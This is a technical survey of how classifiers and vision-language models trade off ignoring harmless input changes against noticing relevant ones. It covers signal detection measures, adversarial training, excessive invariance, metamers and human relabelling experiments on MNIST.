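# When ignoring input changes conflicts with noticing the ones that matter

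## Two ways to respond wrongly to a change

Lighting, camera grain and misspellings can change the input to an image classifier or question-answering model without changing the right answer. Developers want the model's answer to stay the same in these cases, so they train for this, mostly by pairing altered inputs with the original answers. Other changes can be just as small but alter the right answer, such as a different digit on a speed sign or the word "not" in an instruction. Training a model to ignore the first kind of change can also make it less sensitive to the second, and if a test contains only the first kind, the result will look like an improvement.

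### Harmless and relevant changes

Sorting changes into these two kinds requires a source for the correct answer before and after each change. Researchers call this source the labelling oracle, and in practice it is usually a group of people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed altered images of handwritten digits to several people and counted the label as changed only when more than 70% of them agreed on a new one. Their oracle can also answer "none of these" for an image that no longer shows any digit.

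Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, write o(x) for the oracle's answer to an input x, and Δx for a change to that input. The change is harmless ("nuisance" in their terms) if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and relevant ("semantic") if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). The size of the change doesn't matter. Sliding a whole digit sideways alters many pixels but is harmless, while Tramèr and colleagues made a relevant change by altering 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5.

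Whether a change matters depends partly on the task. Shifting the hues in a photograph of a bird won't affect the answer of someone who names the species by its shape, but the same shift in a photograph of a banana may change the right answer to whether the fruit is ripe. Even the bird example holds only when shape is enough to identify the species, and *Feature Dropout* (2022) lists bird identification among the tasks that need colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the same point with red and yellow cars in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. So no list of harmless changes holds for every use of a model.

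### The two errors

A model is invariant to a change if it gives the same output before and after. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the oracle's output changes. If the model was right about the original input, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | Correct | Sensitivity error |
| Relevant change | Invariance error | Correct, if the new answer is the right one |

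The condition in the last cell matters when there are more than two possible answers. A model that reads the altered 3 as an 8 has responded to the change but is still wrong. This is an ordinary mistake, not one of the two errors.

Sensitivity errors are easy to produce in language models. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits a user could make by accident. When the tool edited the wording of multiple-choice science questions but left the answer options unchanged, some right answers became wrong. A separate language model acting as judge had rated the published pairs of original and edited questions as equivalent in meaning.

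*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of invariance errors. It used 197 pairs of images, each with a normal image and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal. A small model, Qwen-3B, counted correctly on 138 of the normal images but gave the old number on 131 of the 138 edited versions. Rewording the question hardly helped, as the model still gave the old number in 120 of 132 cases.

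Terminology varies across the field. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses "invariance error" for how far a model's score moves when a caption is paraphrased, which in the terms above belongs with sensitivity. The paper tested nine models that match images to captions, using both paraphrases and captions with an object, colour or number swapped. Paraphrasing moved the scores of one model, a base version of SigLIP, about seven times as far as those of the older CLIP models. The same SigLIP model preferred the true caption to the swapped one only 47% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with about 87% for CLIP. A model can therefore be worse on both counts at once, and the definitions don't imply that improving on one means getting worse on the other.

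### Why one score misleads

A model that never changes its answer scores 100% on harmless edits, which should leave the answer the same, and 0% on relevant edits, which should change it. Anyone who tests only for stability would rank it above every model that sometimes changes its answer after a harmless edit.

Models that miss some of the changes that matter are common. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models released in 2026 on 175 photographs of ordinary objects and 452 edited copies, each with one essential part removed, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. The models were asked whether the part was visible. They were right 94–100% of the time on the intact originals, but noticed the absence in only 40–70% of the edited copies, compared with 98% for human annotators. Accuracy on the originals alone would suggest that the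 task was nearly solved.

Net accuracy can also hide errors that are offset by corrections. One type of edit in *perturber* swaps easily confused words. It changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely affected accuracy, because similar numbers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

The obvious remedy is to test with both kinds of change and report a score for each. Software testers in language processing have done this for some time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that includes invariance tests, where the answer should stay the same (after a typo, for example), and directional tests, where it should change in a specified way. The two scores can still be hard to interpret, because a method often improves one and worsens the other.

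### Threshold and discriminability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint tone from silence, was designed for this situation. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. On each trial, the observer has some evidence and responds "yes" if the amount exceeds a threshold (also called a criterion). A "yes" is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent.

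For edited inputs, the signal is a relevant change, and "yes" means changing the answer. The hit rate H is the share of relevant edits for which the model changes its answer, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless edits for which it does so. Misses are invariance errors, and false alarms are sensitivity errors.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates together, and raising it lowers both. The only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time is to make the evidence from relevant changes overlap less with the evidence from harmless ones. D-prime measures that separation, as the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their spread:

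d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 10% becomes −1.282, 30% becomes −0.524, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 90% becomes 1.282. A companion measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives the position of the threshold. It is positive when the model tends not to respond and negative when it tends to respond.

A model with 90% hits and 30% false alarms has a d-prime of 1.282 − (−0.524), or 1.81. A second model with 70% hits and 10% false alarms has the same d-prime, 0.524 − (−1.282). The two are equally good at telling relevant from harmless changes, but the second requires more evidence before it responds. A third model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms is better at telling them apart, with a d-prime of 2.56.

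| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy on all 200 edits | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | not defined |
| Responds readily | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Responds reluctantly | 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Discriminates better | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

The two middle models have the same combined accuracy only because their thresholds are equally far from neutral, on opposite sides. Raising the reluctant model's threshold until false alarms fall to 1% would lower hits to about 30% and accuracy to about 65%, but leave d-prime at 1.81.

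D-prime is independent of the threshold only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the second assumption as especially doubtful. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z. When both rates are 0, most researchers set d-prime to 0, which is right for the model that never changes its answer. In other extreme cases, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of trials of each type. Where a model gives graded scores, researchers often prefer the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

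Even so, calculating d-prime can change how a result is interpreted. In the missing-part test, the response is "not visible", and the intact photographs are the cases that call for no response. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed similar shares of the absences in the edited photographs, 50.0% and 46.9%. But Grok also reported a missing part in 5.8% of intact photographs, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which gives d-primes of roughly 1.6 and 2.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed far more absences, 70.1%, with 2.9% false alarms, for a d-prime of about 2.4. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore owe more to a lower threshold for answering "not visible" than to better discrimination. The 0.2% rests on a single answer, though, so ranking those two models would be rash.

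The evidence so far suggests that thresholds and discriminability vary roughly independently in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether attempts to shift a model's response bias do so without changing d-prime. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, while d-prime moved reliably in only 3, and by 0.10 on average. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied when models decide to act, for example by calling a software tool. (The paper uses "sensitivity" to mean discriminability, as psychologists do, which is unrelated to sensitivity errors.) Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal accuracy on one benchmark, 0.65 and 0.64. The first rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the second called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

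Dong and colleagues then moved the threshold deliberately by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations as it ran. Mistral-24B went from calling the tool on 37% of examples to calling it on 55%, and its accuracy fell by about three points. Training on correct answers computed by a rule, by contrast, raised discriminability as well as shifting the threshold.

For every method meant to make a model steadier or more sensitive to changes, we should ask whether it improved discrimination or only moved the threshold. Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile, since the right setting depends on how harmful each mistake is. But it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and reporting only the one that fell hides the increase.

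### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Much of the research on harmless changes began with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. The attacker may usually make only small changes. Researchers measure their size by treating each image as a list of numbers and calculating the distance between the original list and the altered one. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

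These distances are convenient but crude. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph instead. The two changes had the same ℓ2 size, but only replacing the bird was a relevant change.

Adversarial training repeats two steps. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches within the bound ε for the alteration Δ that most increases the model's error. The training procedure then adjusts the model to predict y for the altered image too. The aim is to minimise the average, over the data, of the worst error that any Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε can cause. The procedure always keeps the original label y, and no oracle checks whether that label is still correct for x + Δ. The method therefore assumes, sometimes wrongly, that no change within the bound alters the correct label.

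Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 bound classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and the bound. The two usual scores, clean and attacked accuracy, can't detect invariance errors because both use the original labels.

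### CLIP and vision-language models

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model originally trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training step, which computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch, then adjusts both encoders so that each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image. This is called contrastive training because it moves matching embeddings together and the others apart. To classify a new image, a user writes one description per class and chooses the class whose description has the embedding closest to the image's.

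CLIP is trained only to match captions with images, so training seems to do little to get a detail into the embedding if that detail seldom helps tell one pair in a batch from another. This matters well beyond CLIP because many larger systems use its image encoder as a component, as *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes.

Those larger systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into one embedding per patch. A small network, the projector, converts each embedding into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and generates the answer. Most current systems train the encoder and the language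 model together. The older approach freezes both and trains only the projector. Lee and colleagues revived this approach at large scale, joining an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of 50 million.

### Invariance of the answer and of the representation

A change to an image can get lost at any point along that chain, and the final answer does not show where. Jacobsen and colleagues separate three cases: two inputs may produce the same numbers at an inner layer, the same scores for every possible answer, or only the same top answer. In a plain chain of layers, two images that produce identical numbers at one layer must get the same answer, because every later layer receives the same input. But two images can get the same answer even if their numbers at the inner layers are quite different.

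The difference determines which fixes can work. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) trained image encoders with random colour changes of increasing strength. Stronger changes left less colour information in the representation, and classifiers built on it became worse at recognising flowers and food. Adjusting a later threshold cannot restore colour information that the encoder has discarded.

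Other failures produce the same answers but are milder. Dong and colleagues ask whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask the same about a dangerously wet one. A model may answer "yes" to both. If its internal preference for "yes" is equally strong in both cases, it has ignored the state of the room. If the preference is stronger for the dry room, the model has registered the difference, but its threshold for answering "yes" is too low for the difference to change its answer.

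Luo and colleagues looked for this second pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate photographs with a missing part from the intact originals. The probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.89–0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. This gap could mean that the model represents the change but fails to use it or, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, that the probe picked up traces of the photo editing. Photographs edited with the same tools but with the part left in place would help distinguish the two explanations.

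## Different inputs that a network treats as the same

An image classifier has to give many different images the same output. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduces that list to 1,000 scores. Most of what it discards, such as the exact pattern of the grass behind a dog, should make no difference to the answer. But it discards too much if images of different classes get the same scores. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues showed that this happens in ordinary classifiers with no robustness training. Their paper introduced the idea of excessive invariance as a counterpart to adversarial examples.

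### Swapping the part of an image that the classifier ignores

In most networks, any layer may lose information, so it is hard to find out what the classifier has discarded. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that loses no information until its last step. It turns an image x of d numbers into another list of d numbers, z = F(x), and can be run backwards to recover the original image, x = F⁻¹(z). Part of z, called z_s, contains one score per class, and the highest score determines the answer. The classifier never uses the remaining numbers, z_n. This design reduces accuracy only slightly. The network's top answer on ImageNet was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50, two standard classifiers.

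To test what the scores leave out, they ran images A and B through the network, joined A's scores to B's unused numbers, and ran the network backwards on the combined list:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

Running x* forwards through the network gives the combined list again, so x* must receive exactly A's scores. The procedure does not determine whether x* will look like A or like B.

The first experiment used a problem where a formula gives the right answer. Each input was a point in 100 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, and the network had to tell which. It reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. To see how this is possible, suppose a classifier calculates a point's distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates. One coordinate contributes so little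 to the distance of a typical point that the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary data. But if you increase the missing coordinate of a point on the inner sphere until the point reaches the outer sphere, the classifier will still answer "inner".

x* looked like B on both ImageNet and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, an image that plainly showed B's subject received the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. The evidence is example images, some with coloured artefacts, rather than counted human judgements, but the effect is easy to see. "Exactly the same" may also be slightly too strong in practice, because *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) found that rounding errors can stop common invertible networks from being invertible.

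The failure also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until an ordinary ResNet152 gave it approximately the same scores as another image, even though the content of the two images was quite different.

x* is an invariance error relative to A and a sensitivity error relative to B. Tramèr and colleagues point out that finding invariance errors is trivial if changes can be any size and only the top answer counts, because any 8 that a model classifies as a 3 is an invariance error relative to every real 3. The ImageNet result is much stronger because all 1,000 scores match and the method works for almost any pair of images.

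### Why training leaves useful features unused

Jacobsen and colleagues explain the failure with mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. If ten digits are equally common, the uncertainty about the label is log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. Anything that determines the digit then has 3.32 bits of information about it, and anything unrelated to the digit has 0.

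1. An invertible network loses no information, so the scores and the unused numbers together hold everything the image does: I(y; x) = I(y; z_s, z_n).
2. The chain rule of mutual information splits this total into I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s). The last term is what the unused numbers add once the scores are known.
3. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, penalises a low probability for the correct class. Minimising it pushes up I(y; z_s), or strictly speaking a lower bound on it.
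4. Once I(y; z_s) equals I(y; x), the last term is zero and training has nothing left to gain. But I(y; z_n), the information in the unused numbers taken alone, may still be as large as I(y; x).

In one version of their shiftMNIST dataset, for example, each training image contains an extra pixel whose position gives away the digit. The pixel carries all 3.32 bits of information about the label, and the digit's shape carries nearly all of them. A network can therefore minimise its loss with scores that depend only on the pixel. Once the pixel is known, the shape adds no information about the label, so it can stay entirely in z_n. Turning a 3 into an 8 would then not affect the scores.

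Even without a planted pixel, the numbers that the network ignored were enough to identify the digit. On ordinary MNIST, a second classifier given only those numbers had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the scores themselves.

The argument shows that cross-entropy doesn't require a network to use every informative feature, but showing that networks actually rely on only a few takes separate evidence. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) provides some. In one of its experiments, networks could classify the data using one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features left the area under the ROC curve at 1.0, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) attributes this kind of imbalance to training with cross-entropy, in which features that a network learns quickly hinder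 the learning of others.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that as training data grows, networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features only if the better fit justifies the added complexity. By that reasoning, no amount of similar data would remove a shortcut that is always right in training.

### Penalising the information left over

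The chain rule also works the other way round: I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n). An invertible network can't destroy information about the label, so if training removes it from the unused numbers, the scores have to take it up. Jacobsen and colleagues do this with a second classifier, which tries to predict the label from z_n while the network learns to make it fail:

min over θ, max over φ: −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ(z_s) + Σ yᵢ log qᵢ(z_n)

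Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p and q are the predictions of the network and the second classifier, and θ and φ are their parameters. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be statistically independent. This loss could backfire in an ordinary network, which could satisfy it by discarding the information altogether.

Their theorem covers images that change after training, for example when the planted pixel disappears. It assumes that training has reduced I(y; z_n) to zero and that the change does not make the unused numbers more informative about the label. It also assumes that I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s) after the change, which excludes cases where neither part predicts the label alone but the two together do.

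In the proof, the unused numbers still contain no information about the label, so all the information about the label in the changed images equals I(y; z_s | z_n). By the second assumption, that is at most I(y; z_s), the information in the scores. The scores can't contain more information about the label than the images they are computed from, so they contain exactly as much as the changed images do.

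The theorem as printed makes the stronger claim that the scores still contain all the information in the original images. That cannot be right in general, because replacing every image with a blank one would satisfy both assumptions and leave no information.

The measured effects, all for the same invertible network, were mixed:

| Error rate | Ordinary loss | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test images | 0.39% | 0.38% |
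| Second classifier, using only the unused numbers | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| shiftMNIST, planted pixel removed | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| shiftMNIST, background textures shuffled | 73.71% | 59.99% |

In the last test, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and random textures afterwards. The paper reports that the new method improved on a ResNet by about 38 and 28 percentage points, but on the same network the improvements are about 22 and 14 points. The second classifier was still right 72% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the theorem's starting condition did not hold. Even if it had, the theorem is about information in the scores, and the highest score can still belong to the wrong class.

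Removing the planted pixel doesn't change the digit, so the wrong answers in that test are sensitivity errors, even though they occur because the network had become invariant to shape. Relying on a single feature can therefore cause both kinds of error, and a method that makes the network use more features may reduce both without a trade-off. The evidence for invariance errors is again visual. When Jacobsen and colleagues held the scores fixed and gradually replaced one image's unused numbers with another's, the ordinary network's images turned into different digits, while with the added loss only the style of the digit changed.

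### Images that people cannot recognise

In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen stage matched those for a natural image. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network put the result in the same class as the natural image.

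People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals, but did little better than chance on those from the last stages. The networks classified these late-stage metamers as accurately as the natural images. The pattern was the same when listeners tried to identify words in metamers from two speech-recognition networks.

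Networks trained without any class labels did too, so cross-entropy training on labels can't be the only cause. Training on images that discourage reliance on texture didn't help either.

Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, so a person asked to label one would probably say "none of these", but a classifier without that option has to choose a class. These images show that a network treats far more inputs as the same than people do. That is a weaker result than getting a network to give a clear picture of one object the same scores as a picture of another.

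Much of this extra invariance is specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, and the metamers that other networks did recognise tended to be ones that people also recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, at once, which could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found a similar pattern in models that predict brain activity, where metamers made for one family of networks worked less well for others. If the task required these invariances, we would expect networks trained on it to share more of them.

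### Why adversarial training reduces some collisions but not others

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked for different images with nearly the same representation in the layer just before the scores. They adjusted a source photograph until its representation was as close as possible to that of a different target photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result still looked like the source but had nearly the same representation as the target. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result looked like the target. With this second network, they could get near the target's representation only by allowing changes to the source much larger than the bound used in training.

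Tests with people partly support this. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all the vision networks they tried, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images, and among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues explain that a robust network gives the same answer to images that look the same to people, but it may also treat images that look different to people as the same.

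Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for more extreme cases. They made images as different as possible from a reference at one stage of a network while roughly preserving the network's response for the reference's class. People recognised the robust network's images more often, but this advantage shrank when the search maximised differences at deeper layers. That trend held for networks trained with an ℓ2 bound, but with an ℓ∞ bound, images from deeper layers stayed as recognisable to other robust networks or became more so.

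Adversarial training should make collisions like those in the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues rarer. Their modified photographs are also cases of excessive sensitivity, since a change too small to alter what the source shows moves its representation all the way to the target's, and adversarial training penalises that kind of response. This is consistent with the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that adversarial training increases invariance errors within a fixed distance. The training does not penalise a model for keeping its answer after a relevant change, and within the bound it rewards this.

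The two findings also concern different parts of the network, since a model can keep its answer when its scores change. Suppose an edit turns a dog into a cat, but the scores only move from 9 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" to 5 and 4. The model still answers "dog", which is an invariance error, but there is no collision in the scores or in the layers before them. Language models are an extreme case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that models of the usual design almost surely give any two different prompts different internal states, but they can give both prompts the same wrong answer.

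Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, studied the network's final output directly. For example, they started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step towards one of a terrier, removing the part of each step that would have changed the network's confidence in "goose". The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still confidently classified it as a goose. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

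They then blended each original photograph with pairs of these end images and measured the average confidence in the original class. It was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, which suggests that robustness training had made the final answer more invariant. The order was reversed in DeiT-S, a network of a different design. Average confidence was 0.68 for the ordinary version and 0.59 for the robust one, although the robust version was also less confident about the original photographs. People might disagree about what a blend of three photographs shows, so high confidence in the original class is not always a mistake.

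## Why robustness within a fixed distance can hide real changes

Adversarial training and certified defences both use a perturbation bound ε, which the developer chooses before training and applies to every image and to changes in every direction. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single bound can separate harmless from relevant changes, because many harmless changes are larger than relevant ones. A small bound leaves out the large harmless changes, while a bound big enough to include them also includes relevant changes, which the model then learns to ignore. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) contains earlier versions of this argument and the main experiment.

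### One radius for every change

The argument needs definitions of the two errors that limit the size of the change. Both definitions start with an image x that the model f and the oracle O label the same way, and an altered image x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

- x* is a bounded sensitivity example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is a bounded invariance example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and the oracle gives x* a real label rather than "none of these".

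The first definition does not mention O(x*). Like adversarial training, it assumes that every change within ε is harmless. If that is true, invariance examples exist only beyond ε, and robustness within ε does no damage. Whether it is true for a given image depends on the size of the smallest change that turns it into another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor "none of these" }

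This value varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one bound for a whole dataset.

Even a separate bound for each image wouldn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all the images that share its label are closer to x than any image with a different label. Otherwise the distance is misaligned.

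Suppose that shifting a handwritten 8 sideways gives an image at distance 6 from the original, and erasing parts of its loops gives a 3 at distance 4. With a bound of 3, training covers neither image, so the model may still change its answer for the shifted 8. With a bound of 5, training requires the model to call the 3 an 8 and still doesn't cover the shifted 8. Covering the shifted 8 takes a bound of at least 6, and any bound that large also covers the 3.

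Photographs have the same problem, as in the goldfinch and pineapple example. In a similar example from Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry was a smaller change in ℓ2 distance (23.2) than a nearly imperceptible alteration of the same picture (24.3). They acknowledge the example is a little ambiguous because the picture contains two objects.

The conflict comes from using a single distance to describe which changes are harmless. It doesn't show that a model must make one error or the other. A network trained with a bound of 3 might happen to classify both the shifted 8 and the 3 correctly, and people do so easily.

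### Why a better distance is hard to find

Researchers could replace pixel distance with a measure closer to human judgement, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance perfectly aligned with that judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They store one labelled example of each digit and give every new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is an 8, only the stored 8 shares its label, so by the definition of alignment the stored 8 is the closest. This method always gives the right label, so an aligned distance is enough to build a perfect classifier. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

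The lemma is correct, but alignment is a very strict requirement, because every 8 that anyone could draw has to be closer to every other 8 than to anything else. A developer who only wants a model to ignore small shifts could instead use a distance that lines up two digits before comparing them. In the example above, the shifted 8 would then be at distance 0, and the 3 would still be some way off. So the lemma rules out a general solution, but not distances that handle particular harmless changes.

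### Digits that people relabelled

To find out whether real models make these errors, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes that alter the right answer. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained networks to resist large changes. Their procedure for changing as few pixels as possible had four steps:

1. Take a test image, say an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
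2. Rotate those images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, and shear and resize them. Pick the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
3. Sort the pixels that differ substantially into clusters, and copy every possible combination of clusters into the 8.
4. Use an image-generating model to estimate which candidate looks most like the new digit.

Successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ distance, the procedure blended the test image towards another digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These bounds are common for MNIST but very large compared with the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor.

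The procedure does not use the network being tested, so it cannot exploit the quirks of any particular network. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Their labels for the unaltered digits were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Type of change | Automated: people changed the label | Handmade: people changed the label |
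|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (few pixels) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% is probably too high if 70% of the judges had to agree on each new label. The paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 for only 100 images. The 2019 version gives 48 new labels under the same rule, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 rather than 21 for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The higher figures may count every image whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of the judges chose it.

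Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled images to six networks that each classified 99% of clean digits correctly. The table shows how often each network agreed with the new human label. An asterisk marks a change that the defence was not built to resist.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
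| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ bound 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 bound 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All three results for the ℓ2 network fall outside its bound, including the lowest score in the ℓ0 column. So do both ℓ∞ results for ℓ0-Sparse, and the ℓ0 and 0.4 results for the ℓ∞ network. The networks' wrong answers in these tests are still errors, but they don't contradict the robustness claims made for the defences. The entries without an asterisk are also all lower than the undefended network's.

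Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cut at 0.5, before a network processes the image. This removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. But someone can add grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and the network will receive the same image as before. Binary-ABS also converts pixels to black or white. Under attacks of up to 0.4, it kept the old label 60% of the time, which counts as a good result, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits.

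How much worse the defended networks look depends on which version's undefended network they are compared with. In the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, compared with 80% and 33% in the version a year later. The defended networks' ℓ0 scores were the same in both versions, so ABS and the ℓ∞ network look no worse on ℓ0 changes than the 2019 undefended network. The samples are also small, as the 33% comes from 21 images.

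A better-controlled test used networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their training bound. Agreement with people fell as the bound rose from 0 to 0.4. Robustness hardly extended beyond the bound, since a network trained at 0.3 withstood 92% of attacks of size 0.3 but only 7% of attacks of size 0.4. Excess invariance extended further. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors than the undefended network on changes of 0.3 and above, even though it withstood only 6% of attacks of size 0.3.

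### A correct proof about the wrong labels

The attacks used to test robustness might miss a weakness, so some researchers build networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically. One such network provably keeps giving the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the model on all 100 of their automated images with changes of up to 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. It gave 96% of them their original label, a higher share than was guaranteed. But it agreed with the human judges on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

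A network that ignored the alterations would get those same two scores. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that always gave the original answer would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

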